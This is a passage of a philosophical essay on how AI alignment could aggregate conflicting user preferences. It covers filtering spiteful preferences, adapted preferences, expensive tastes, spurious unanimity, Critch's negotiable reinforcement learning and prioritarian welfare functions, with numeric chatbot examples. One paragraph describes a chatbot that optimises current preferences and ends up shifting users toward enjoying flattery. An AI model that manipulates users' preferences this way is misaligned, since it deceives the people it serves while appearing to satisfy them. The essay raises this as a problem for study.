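where w is the well-being a person gets from her own life and c is how much Ann cares about Bob. If c is negative, Ann wants Bob to do badly, and Russell thinks designers may reasonably have the machine ignore that part of her utility. He recognises that pride and envy have the same mathematical effect. A student who wants the best essay in the class is worse off when other essays improve, but this is a much more ordinary preference than a wish to hurt someone.

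A designer would have to know people's motives to apply any of these filters to their choices. An annotator who marks down a faith-affirming reply may find it badly written, think it misleads people, or dislike believers. Asking for reasons helps only if people give honest ones. Requests are probably easier to filter than preferences, because a model can refuse to help harass someone whatever the user's motive.

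Dworkin's filter would also remove most people's moral convictions. People who don't want a chatbot to help with cruelty to animals, or who want strangers to receive accurate medical advice, have external preferences. The developer can include the strangers' own preferences by surveying them, but it can't survey the animals. Excluding external preferences is therefore safe only if the average already includes everyone who matters, and deciding who that is requires a moral judgement. Harsanyi's narrower filter also requires a moral judgement, because people disagree about whether a given attitude is malice or a sincere moral belief.

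Filtering can even override a unanimous preference. Suppose Ann and Bob are feuding, and each gets a well-being of 0.9 from a good reply and 0.3 from a poor one. If each person's utility is their own well-being minus one and a half times the other's, both have a utility of −0.45 when they both get good replies and −0.15 when they both get poor ones. Both would therefore prefer the poor replies, but a developer who ignores their spite will give them good ones. That seems right, but it means she no longer applies the Pareto condition to people's actual preferences, only to those that pass her filter.

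### Preferences shaped by deprivation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have adjusted, without anyone choosing this, to what is available. The title comes from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen made the same point about poverty. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but hardly any widows said their health was poor or indifferent, although widows were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who weren't angry about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to think they were entitled to it.

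A similar problem could affect a chatbot. Suppose half of its users speak a language in which its replies have always been poor, and they have come to expect little. A better model would raise their utility from 0.70 to 0.75. The other users are used to good service and would gain 0.15 from a similar upgrade. If the developer can afford only one upgrade, maximising average utility means giving it to the people who already have the better product.

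Better information might solve part of this problem, because people who had tried good replies in their own language might want them more. Harsanyi defines utility by informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His test case is addiction. If an addict concludes after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he keeps giving in. Harsanyi also accepts a dying patient's decision, after similar reflection, to keep taking addictive painkillers, and Freud's decision to refuse strong painkillers so that he could think clearly.

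But some adapted preferences would survive full information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that preferences adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment need not be any more or less informed than the ones they replaced. A woman may know exactly what an education offers and still not want one, because everyone around her has always treated education as something for men. Nussbaum responds with a list of basic capabilities, including health and education, that every person should have the opportunity to exercise.

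A utilitarian can also average well-being instead of preferences. But if well-being means happiness, the women who had learned to live without clean water may have been less unhappy than an outsider would expect. The utilitarian then needs a broader account, in which ill health is bad for people even if they don't mind it. A developer who adopts such an account has to take a position on what makes a life go well, and some users will disagree.

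Harsanyi rejects that step. He argues that it is morally wrong to make competent adults live by other people's values, and that nobody has rational grounds for defining someone else's interests by those values. But his own method is not fully neutral. As he acknowledges, whoever estimates a person's informed preferences must rely on their own best information, so two developers could attribute different preferences to the same user. He also excludes "spurious" preferences, including those that come from compulsion or self-deception. He thinks that the more pointless a preference looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance, and he applies this to Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. A chatbot developer who followed him could discount the preferences of users who simply have unusual interests.

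Harsanyi is more cautious about acting on such judgements. He says we may decline to support an activity we think is bad for someone, but may use force to stop it only if it would do utterly intolerable harm or seriously damage other people. In his example, nobody has to buy an alcoholic another drink, but nobody may physically stop him from drinking. On this view, a chatbot may refuse to help a user with something self-destructive. The distinction between refusing help and using force is less reassuring if people depend on a few chatbots for most of their information, because a refusal might then leave them with no practical alternative.

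AI systems can also cause preferences to adapt. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a system that optimises for a person's current preferences may end up shifting or manipulating them. If a flattering chatbot makes its users enjoy flattery, their utility could rise from 0.6 to 0.9 without the advice getting any better, and this would count as a success if the target is average utility. In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that a machine might also consider people's preferences about how their preferences change. Many users would object to a chatbot that trained them to like flattery, but considering that objection helps only if the chatbot hasn't changed it too.

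### Expensive tastes

In a 1981 article on equality of welfare, Dworkin describes a man called Louis who deliberately acquires expensive tastes for plovers' eggs and vintage claret. A society that tried to make everyone equally satisfied would have to give Louis more money than other people, which seems unfair because he chose to acquire those tastes.

Maximizing average utility usually has the opposite effect. Suppose a short answer uses one unit of a chatbot company's computing and raises a typical user's utility by 0.5. Louis has taught himself to enjoy only fully researched essays, each of which uses 20 units and also raises his utility by 0.5. If computing is scarce, the company should serve other users first, because it could help twenty of them with the computing needed to please Louis.

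However, serving a blind user who needs detailed descriptions of images might also take 20 units. The utilities are the same as in Louis's case too, so a developer who maximises the average treats her just like him. Sen criticised utilitarianism for this reason. If a disability makes it harder for someone to turn income into well-being, a utilitarian may give her less income than other people.

Expensive tastes can still benefit the people who have them when resources aren't a constraint. Suppose Louis once got a utility of 0.6 from short answers and 0.7 from essays, and now gets 0.1 and 0.9. When the developer chooses a default length for everybody, his preference for essays counts eight times as much as it did before. He has more influence than other users, who never learned to despise short answers.

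To treat Louis and the blind user differently, a designer would need to know how each preference arose and whether the person could have avoided it. Dworkin held people responsible for tastes they identify with, but not for cravings they wish they didn't have. To apply this test, a company would have to ask users intrusive questions and judge their answers. Providing accessibility features as a right is simpler, though it means deciding in advance that some needs matter more than equally strong tastes.

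The utilitarian answer relies on incentives. If a rule rewards people for developing expensive tastes, more people will develop them, and there will be less for everyone else. This gives a developer a reason not to reward Louis that doesn't depend on judging essays. Harsanyi makes a related point about someone who would enjoy caviar only after training his palate. We shouldn't credit him with that enjoyment now, because his utility from caviar depends on whether he has had the training. Whether the training is worth its cost is a separate question, and for an expensive taste it may well not be.

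### Norms instead of averages

Supporters of preference-based alignment know about these difficulties. Russell himself lists antisocial preferences and preference change among the problems for his approach, as the published version of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, who wrote that paper, argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. They therefore see preferences as useful evidence of what matters to people, but don't think an AI system should aim to satisfy them, even with a better filter.

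Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet standards suited to its role. For a chatbot, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a user must choose between options that are hard to compare, it helps her understand them without deciding which is best. It also respects the values behind her requests and may refuse to harm other people. A hostile preference then needs no special treatment, because a good assistant wouldn't act on it.

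When people disagree about the standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them. In the earlier example of a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, copyright holders could have a veto. A developer collecting judgements about harm might choose annotators from the groups most at risk, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This would produce many systems with different norms, instead of one that maximises a single score for humanity.

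Some of their reasons are practical. They argue that no company that could realistically build an impartially benevolent planner has an incentive to do so, and that building one would concentrate power dangerously. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

A utilitarian can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard we use to judge the results, and they grant that a utilitarian-style theory might justify the norms they favour. Mill made a similar point about navigation, which is based on astronomy even though sailors rely on an almanac calculated in advance. A model might raise average utility in the long run by respecting copyright, because authors would then keep writing. The remaining dispute is about what to do when the norm that people would agree to produces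 a lower average than some alternative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep to the agreement, and they see it as an advantage that their approach doesn't need one ranking of consequences for everyone.

Their proposal depends on what happens if negotiations fail. Suppose the majority and minority users in the 90/10 example negotiate, and policy A stays in place unless they agree on something else. The majority already has its favourite policy, so it can refuse any change. If the chatbot would instead shut down without an agreement, leaving everyone with zero, the majority has much more reason to accept B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that mutual benefit may not be enough for fairness, and lean towards Scanlon's requirement that nobody could reasonably reject the standards. But that test also requires someone to compare the majority's loss with the minority's, though less precisely than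 an average does.

They also allow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which reduces the need for actual negotiation. For example, a developer could ask a language model to predict the objections of everyone affected. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts this kind of simulation with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's demand for actual discussion with those people. It reports that current simulations fall short of standards of deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

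### The fair treatment of claims

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), give more importance to how people arrive at the principles that AI should follow. They mainly criticise the proposals that AI should follow human intentions, or should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither properly addresses the need to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about what is valuable. Gabriel and Keeling therefore want to align AI with principles that come from a fair process and can be justified publicly.

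The same objection applies to average utility. A developer can tell the ten minority users that policy A has the highest average, but this is a good reason only for someone who already thinks the average is what matters. Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that the task is to find principles people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to find the true moral theory.

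People could choose principles for AI from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* points out that the public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, also favour impartial deliberation for choosing principles and for guiding an AI system's own moral reasoning.

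Utilitarians can reply that a fair process may still select average utility as the target. Harsanyi's observer is also behind a veil, and she chooses the policy with the highest average utility. Gabriel and Keeling could accept that result if it came from a fair process, but they couldn't assume it at the start. The process also needs a rule for settling disagreements among the participants. Choosing principles instead of replies may make disagreements easier to discuss, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for a model is itself a product of preference aggregation, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between its principles.

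Considering people's claims helps with hostile preferences. The ten believers have a claim to useful replies to their own messages, while the other 90 users have a much weaker claim to decide what the believers read. The developer can say this without investigating anyone's motives. She still has to decide what people have a claim to, and a utilitarian will ask why a claim that doesn't reflect what people need or want should outweigh a larger benefit to others.

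Russell's approach offers another way to take fairness into account. He takes preferences to cover everything a person cares about, which can include other people being treated fairly. Suppose each of the 100 users in the 90/10 example would lose 0.05 from knowing that the chatbot neglects the minority. The average for policy A would fall from 0.82 to 0.77, below B's 0.78. Russell would count the wish for others to be treated fairly, because he excludes only ill will. Dworkin's filter would remove it along with the hostile preferences, because it is also an external preference, and the developer would choose A again.

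## What if people disagree because they believe different things?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. People can agree on how often a language model gives each reply, because its policy fixes this. But a reply's effect on people depends on facts outside the model, such as whether a medicine works, and people disagree about those facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that much disagreement comes from different beliefs. For example, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them. The assumption of shared probabilities is easy to overlook, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions it only in a footnote to its account of Harsanyi's argument.

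### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Suppose a machine acting for Ann and Bob can either do nothing, which gives each of them a utility of 0, or take an action whose result depends on an event E.

| | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| E occurs | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| E does not occur | −2 | +1 | −1 |

Ann thinks E has a probability of 0.9, so she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Bob thinks the probability is 0.1, so he also expects 0.7. Both approve, so the Pareto condition requires the machine to act. But the sum of their utilities will be −1 whatever happens.

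"Average utility" is ambiguous here. If we calculate each person's expected utility from their own probabilities, the average is 0.7. If we use the same probability of E for both people, the average is −0.5, whatever that probability is. The two calculations always give the same result when people share the same beliefs, so Harsanyi didn't have to choose between them.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country must decide whether to accept a free bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to end the country's traditional way of life. The other group loves that way of life and wants the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience. At least one group is wrong about what the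 bridge will do.

Mongin argues that the agreement itself is no reason to build the bridge, because the reasons behind it conflict. The bridge might still be worth building, but an observer has to work out which group is right, and the unanimous preference doesn't help with that.

Mongin thinks the problem also arises when everyone knows the consequences. Suppose the bridge will certainly end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both would rather have the bridge than not. Mongin would disregard this agreement too. That seems too strict, since nobody is mistaken and everyone gets the outcome they prefer. A utilitarian can reject this part of his argument and still accept the part about conflicting beliefs.

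A developer who wants to raise average utility has to decide whether Ann and Bob's bet is an improvement, which is a different question from whether they should be allowed to make it. Adults are free to bet with each other, and few people would want to stop Ann and Bob from betting privately.

### Why one group can't average both

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) asked whether a group can choose as a rational individual does, with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. They also required that the group share its members' beliefs when those are all the same, and that it never choose an option when every member would prefer another. They proved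 that only dictatorial procedures for combining beliefs satisfy these conditions, which means the group adopts one member's probabilities.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and utilities separately. He used the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to people who form their own probabilities. The result applies when the individuals and the group all satisfy these axioms, there is some minimal agreement among the individuals, and their probabilities or utilities are independent, meaning that nobody's are a weighted combination of other people's. With weaker Pareto conditions, the group must take either its probabilities or its utilities from one person. With the strong Pareto condition, no solution exists except in special cases, which the working-paper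 version (Mongin 1993) identifies as those where everyone has the same utilities or everyone has the same probabilities.

Ann and Bob's action shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the group gives Ann's utility a weight of a and Bob's a weight of b, and assigns E a probability of p. The action is then worth

a(3p − 2) + b(1 − 3p).

If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, both terms are negative, so the group rejects an action that both members want. If p is above 2/3, a large enough weight on Ann's utility makes the total positive. But suppose we multiply Bob's stakes by 100, so that he loses 200 or gains 100. Both members still approve, but the group needs a hundred times as much weight on Ann to approve too. Since Bob's stakes could be larger still, the group can always respect their agreement only if b is zero. If p is below 1/3, the group must ignore Ann by the same reasoning.

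The group can't keep both its axioms and the Pareto condition. According to Mongin, most writers would drop the Pareto condition. The alternative is to calculate each person's expected utility from their own beliefs, which satisfies the Pareto condition but leaves the group without a single view of the facts.

### Counting only some agreements

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto condition to options whose outcomes depend only on events to which everyone assigns the same probabilities. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. The restricted condition doesn't apply to Ann and Bob's action, because they disagree about the probability of E.

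Gilboa and colleagues prove that, under Savage's axioms, this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. The part about utilities is Harsanyi's result. The part about probabilities is more surprising, since the condition doesn't mention society's beliefs. To see how it follows, suppose everyone thinks an event has a probability of 1/2. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The condition requires society to be indifferent too, so society must also assign the event a probability of 1/2. The proof extends this reasoning to all events. As with Harsanyi's theorem, making the weights positive requires further conditions.

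However, people can agree on a probability and all be wrong because each has only part of the information. In an example from Mongin, one ball in ten in an urn is white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both happen to draw white. Each thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the other did the same, so both say that the total number of white balls drawn is even with probability 0.1. Averaging their answers also gives 0.1, but an observer who hears both answers can infer that both drew white, so the total is certain to be even. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that the restricted Pareto condition forces society to accept agreements of this kind. The problem disappears if Ann and Bob hear each other's answers, because each can then make the same inference as the observer.

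When people learn something new, the best decision can also depend on whether we average their probabilities before or after they update. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. The duel has an average utility of 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second wins, because the first man badly wants to live and the second doesn't mind dying. Calling it off gives 0. Their averaged probabilities are 0.5 that the first man is stronger and would win, 0.1 that the second is, and 0.4 that the second has a better weapon and would win. Then both learn that he has no such weapon. If we update the averaged probabilities, the first man's chance of winning is 0.83 and the duel is worth about 0.08, so it is better to fight. If each man updates his own beliefs before we average them, the chance is 0.72 and the duel is worth −0.19, so it is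 better to call it off.

Dietrich's solution is to multiply people's probabilities together, each raised to a power that reflects the person's weight, and rescale the results to add up to one. He still adds utilities. He proves that only rules of this form let a group update consistently, given continuity and a very weak Pareto condition. A drawback is that anyone with a positive weight who assigns a possibility zero probability rules it out for the whole group.

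Pivato and Tchouante think it is a mistake to use one theorem to settle both what to believe, which is a question about evidence, and how to weigh people's interests, which is a question of ethics. They apply a Pareto condition only to gambles whose probabilities people nearly agree on whatever else they believe, such as a bet on a distant decimal digit of some measured quantity. This is enough to derive a weighted sum of utilities, and it doesn't constrain society's probabilities. A developer could therefore accept Harsanyi's conclusion about utilities without settling factual questions by averaging opinions.

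*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a less restrictive test of which agreements count. It starts from the idea that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes can't. A unanimous preference passes if some single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone, even if nobody holds those beliefs. Ann and Bob's action fails because it benefits Ann only if the probability of E is above 2/3 and Bob only if that probability is below 1/3.

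The test becomes harder to apply when people don't have exact probabilities. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show that spurious unanimity can arise even between people who consider the same range of probabilities reasonable, if they rely on different parts of it. They avoid the resulting impossibility by counting only agreements between people with the same tastes. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) instead lets society keep a set of averaged beliefs rather than settle on one.

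### A machine that settles bets

A machine that serves people with different beliefs for a long time will see evidence about who was right. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, asked in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) how such a machine should behave if the people who build it want a Pareto optimal policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if every alternative that is better for one person is worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

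In his example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, whom we can again call Ann and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

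A robot that keeps fixed weights on their utilities can't follow this policy. With equal weights it always splits the cake, because 20 is more than half of 30. A weight above two thirds on either person makes it give that person everything, whatever the colour. Critch proved that a Pareto optimal policy must instead change the weights as the machine makes observations:

new weight on a person ∝ starting weight × probability the person gave to what the machine has observed.

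Suppose Ann and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Ann gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.45 and 0.05, which become 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to one. With these new weights, giving Ann the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Ann gets the cake. If she and Bob made the same predictions about a second, independent observation and it also came out red, her weight would rise to about 0.99.

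The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but a larger weight for Ann doesn't mean that her interests matter more. Before anyone sees the cake, Ann expects it to look red and Bob expects it to look green, so each cares mostly about what the robot will do in the case they expect. A plan that satisfies both has to favour Ann if the cake looks red and Bob if it looks green. If they had the same beliefs, their weights would stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

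*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a simulated agent crossing a frozen lake. One person wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that one move in five would slip. When moves always worked, the agent set off towards the second goal but turned towards the first after eight successful moves. Each success had multiplied the first person's weight relative to the second's by 1.25, for a total increase of about sixfold. When moves could slip, the first move slipped. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

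### Is it fair to reward good predictions?

The best argument for shifting weights is that everyone agreed to them. Critch wanted to make it easier for countries or companies to build one AI system together instead of competing ones, and they are more likely to cooperate if each expects to do well. Someone who loses a bet they freely accepted has less reason to complain than someone whose interests were given no weight from the start.

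But the cake policy is itself a case of spurious unanimity. Splitting the cake gives Ann and Bob a total utility of 40, while the bet gives them 30 whatever colour the cake is. A developer who wants the highest average utility would therefore split the cake, whichever single set of probabilities they used to measure it. So whether the machine should bet depends on whether it is meant to carry out an agreement or to make people better off.

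Being right about the facts also doesn't make someone's needs more important. If a chatbot gave more weight to users whose predictions came true, a good forecaster would gain influence over how it talks to grieving people. Users with less access to reliable information would lose influence, though they may be the ones who most need the chatbot's help.

Agreements can also break down. Desai and colleagues found that the losing person's expected reward dropped sharply once the agent changed direction, and they warn that this person may be tempted to end the cooperation. A reviewer of the paper doubted that people would accept a Pareto optimal policy they saw as unfair, or that they could describe their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work.

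Another reviewer suggested that the rule rewards people for reporting beliefs that match reality, which would discourage cheating. Critch was more cautious and listed honest reporting as an unsolved problem. The cake example supports him, because Ann can gain by hiding how sure she is. Suppose she claims to think red and green are equally likely. If the cake looks red, her weight rises to 0.83 and she still gets all of it. If it looks green, her weight falls only to 0.36, and the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. By her real beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18.

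The theorem also assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, learning that Bob is confident might make Ann less confident in her own belief, especially if he has seen evidence that she hasn't. Critch suggests that people might then trade influence over the machine for information. For most disagreements, it would probably be better to share the evidence first and bet only on what people still disagree about.

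### Using the model's own estimate

A developer could instead average everyone's utilities using the model's best estimate of the facts. Economists call this the ex post approach. It takes people's utilities for outcomes as given, but not their beliefs about which outcomes will occur.

Suppose 100 people with the same illness ask a chatbot about a herbal remedy. Compared with standard treatment, the remedy is worth 1 to each of them if it works and −0.5 if it doesn't, because it delays their recovery. Seventy of them think it has an 80% chance of working, and the other 30 think it has a 10% chance. If we use each person's own beliefs, recommending the remedy is worth 0.385 on average. But if clinical trials suggest a 5% chance, recommending it is really worth −0.425. Averaging everyone's probabilities doesn't correct the majority's mistake, because it gives a 59% chance and the same value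 of 0.385.

This is a strong case for using the model's estimate, but people must then accept that the model may reject something all of them want, based on a judgement they may be unable to check. They must also trust the company that trained it, since the company's choices influence what the model believes. If the model is wrong, it may repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations.

Mongin points out that the ex post approach doesn't specify how the observer should form its probabilities, beyond using all the relevant information. Some of that information comes from the people themselves. In the urn example, the observer learns the truth only by asking Ann and Bob what they believe. A model could likewise treat widespread reports of a side effect as evidence, without treating them as votes on whether the medicine causes it.

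The ex post approach is also hard to apply to preference data, because it needs people's utilities for outcomes, but annotators compare replies. Someone who prefers the reply recommending the remedy probably does so because she thinks the remedy works, so her utility for the reply already reflects that belief. Replacing her belief with the model's would require asking her about an outcome instead, for example how bad a month's delay in recovery would be.

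Even her answer to that may depend on what she expects to happen during the month. Broome and others criticize the ex post approach on similar grounds, arguing that what we call an outcome is never final because its value depends on further uncertain consequences. Mongin, who reports this criticism, finds it powerful. In practice, a developer has to treat something as the outcome, and a month of illness is at least closer to what the patient cares about than the wording of a reply.

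The approach is hardest to accept when beliefs are part of how people live. A faith-affirming reply may comfort a grieving user whether or not there is an afterlife. But if she also wants to hear only what is true, the model would have to use its own probability of an afterlife to estimate the reply's value to her. A developer could let the model rely on its own estimates about medicine and defer to users about religion. The developer would then need a rule for questions that involve both, such as whether to pray for a sick child or take the child to a doctor.

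## What would a model do under other welfare functions?

Suppose the developer knows every user's utilities, can compare both gains and levels between people, and relies on one estimate of the facts. She still has to combine 100 utilities into one score for each policy. Averaging is one way to do this, and the choice of welfare function can determine whether her chatbot runs policy A, B or C.

### A family with the average at one end

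Many of the alternatives belong to a single family:

W = (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

The number ε is zero or more and sets how much extra weight goes to people with low utility. A small gain for someone whose utility is u raises W in proportion to 1/u^ε. At ε = 0, everyone's gains count equally and W is the average. At ε = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so we use the average of the logarithms of people's utilities instead. This ranks policies in the same order as Nash welfare, which is the product of the utilities. A small gain for a minority user with utility 0.1 then counts nine times as much as the same gain for a majority user with utility 0.9. As ε grows without limit, W's ranking of policies approaches that of maximin, which counts only the worst-off person's utility.

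In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin derives this family from a few conditions. He assumes that it doesn't matter which person has which utility, and that raising anyone's utility improves the outcome. He also assumes separability, which means that people whose utility is the same in two outcomes don't affect which ranks higher. If the ranking is also continuous, so that tiny changes in utility never cause sudden reversals, the score must be a sum g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ) for some increasing function g. Moulin then requires that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number leave the ranking unchanged, which restricts g to powers and logarithms.

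For the last condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, Moulin requires that a transfer of utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never make things worse if it narrows the gap between them and leaves the total unchanged. This rules out negative values of ε. At ε = −1, for example, the score is half the average of squared utilities, so taking all of one person's utility and giving it to another would raise the score.

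We can now find where the choice changes in the 90/10 example. Policy B overtakes A when the minority's gain from the switch outweighs the majority's loss, so we need the value of ε at which

90 × (0.9^(1−ε) − 0.8^(1−ε)) = 10 × (0.6^(1−ε) − 0.1^(1−ε)).

At ε = 0.5, the left side is 4.88 and the right side is 4.58, so A is still ahead. At ε = 0.6, they are 3.97 and 4.17, so B is ahead. The two sides are equal at about ε = 0.56.

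Replacing B with C costs each of the 90 majority users 0.15 and gives each of the ten minority users only 0.05. When ε is above 1, C scores higher than B if

0.9 × (0.65/0.8)^(ε−1) + 0.1 × (0.65/0.6)^(ε−1) > 1.

The first term is almost zero when ε is large, so the condition is roughly that 1.083^(ε−1) exceeds 10, which happens near ε = 30. At that value, a small gain for someone at 0.6 counts more than 5,000 times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.8. B is therefore best over a very wide range of ε, so a developer who wants to give some priority to badly off users doesn't have to decide exactly how much.

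The table gives the results for these and several other functions. For the family above, each score is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution of utilities. This puts the rows on the same scale.

| Welfare function | A | B | C | Choice | Main condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ε = 0) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 | A | Counting an equalising transfer as an improvement |
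| Nash welfare (ε = 1) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | B | Independence from where each person's zero lies |
| Harmonic mean (ε = 2) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 | B | The same |
| Maximin | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | C | Counting gains for anyone but the worst off |
| Rank-weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | B | Separability |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | A | Counting gains for anyone but the middle person |
| Average with a floor of 0.5 | excluded | 0.78 | 0.65 | B | Continuity |

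The geometric mean for A, for instance, is 0.9^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 = 0.72. The exponents are the shares of users in each group.

### Priority for the worse off

Every member of the family with ε above zero is prioritarian, because it applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's utility, then adds up the results. Utility here measures well-being, not just strength of preference. Parfit brought the idea to wide attention in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, where he stated it as "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

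Parfit takes his example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined choosing between moving to the suburbs, which would suit his healthy child, and moving to the city, where his other child could get medical treatment. Parfit supposes that the healthy child would have a well-being of 25 in the suburbs and 20 in the city, while the sick child would have 9 in the suburbs and 10 in the city. The suburbs have the higher total, 34 to 30. Nagel thought it was more urgent to help the sick child, even though she would gain less.

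With these numbers, a mild priority for the worse off doesn't justify the move to the city. Nash welfare is still higher in the suburbs (25 × 9 = 225) than in the city (20 × 10 = 200). In the family of welfare functions above, the city is better only when ε is more than about 1.9. So two people can both believe in priority for the worse off and still disagree about where the family should live. Parfit accepted that his view doesn't specify how much priority to give, and that we have to use our judgement.

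Nagel called the move to the city egalitarian, but Parfit argued that concern for the worse off doesn't have to rest on a belief that inequality is bad. If inequality is bad in itself, the world would be in one way better if sighted people went blind, even if nobody benefited. Parfit called this the "Levelling Down Objection". It doesn't apply to a prioritarian, who wants to help the sick child for the child's own sake and not to reduce the inequality between the two children.

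This difference in reasons doesn't have to affect what a model does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a theorem showing that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. In the 90/10 example, we can reproduce the Nash welfare ranking by subtracting a penalty of 0.098 from A's average, 0.003 from B's and nothing from C's. An egalitarian who used those penalties would choose the same policies as the prioritarian.

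The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed prioritarianism as a way to evaluate public policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with an argument for it that uses conditions much like Moulin's. The argument concerns rankings that depend only on people's well-being, treat everyone alike and rate an outcome as better whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Such a ranking must be prioritarian if it also satisfies separability, continuity and the strict form of the Pigou–Dalton principle, which requires that a transfer that narrows a gap in well-being count as an improvement. The average fails only this last condition, so a utilitarian can accept all the others.

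Utilitarians reply that they already have a good reason to help the badly off, who are usually easier to help. An extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Once the measure of each person's benefit reflects this, they see no reason to discount the rich person's benefit again. Parfit's view differs in giving priority to the worse off even when they are harder to help. This seems to be a basic moral disagreement that the axioms restate but don't settle.

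Prioritarianism is also hard to apply to chatbot replies, because someone who gets a bad reply may have a much better life than someone who gets a good one. Parfit considers whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, to people who are worse off at the time, or to the most urgent needs, and for most of his discussion he assumes that the first two coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia's formula uses lifetime well-being. If a developer did the same, the case for B could almost disappear. Suppose the rest of each user's life is worth 50, on a scale where the chatbot adds between 0.1 and 0.9. Majority and minority users are then nearly equally well off, so a prioritarian would weight their gains almost equally and pick A unless ε were nearly 60.

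A developer who transforms the utilities of replies therefore gives priority to people the chatbot serves badly. She can defend that as fair treatment of her customers, but it isn't Parfit and Adler's view. To apply their view, she would have to know how users' lives are going and give more weight to poor or sick users, even when the chatbot already serves them well.

### Multiplying utilities

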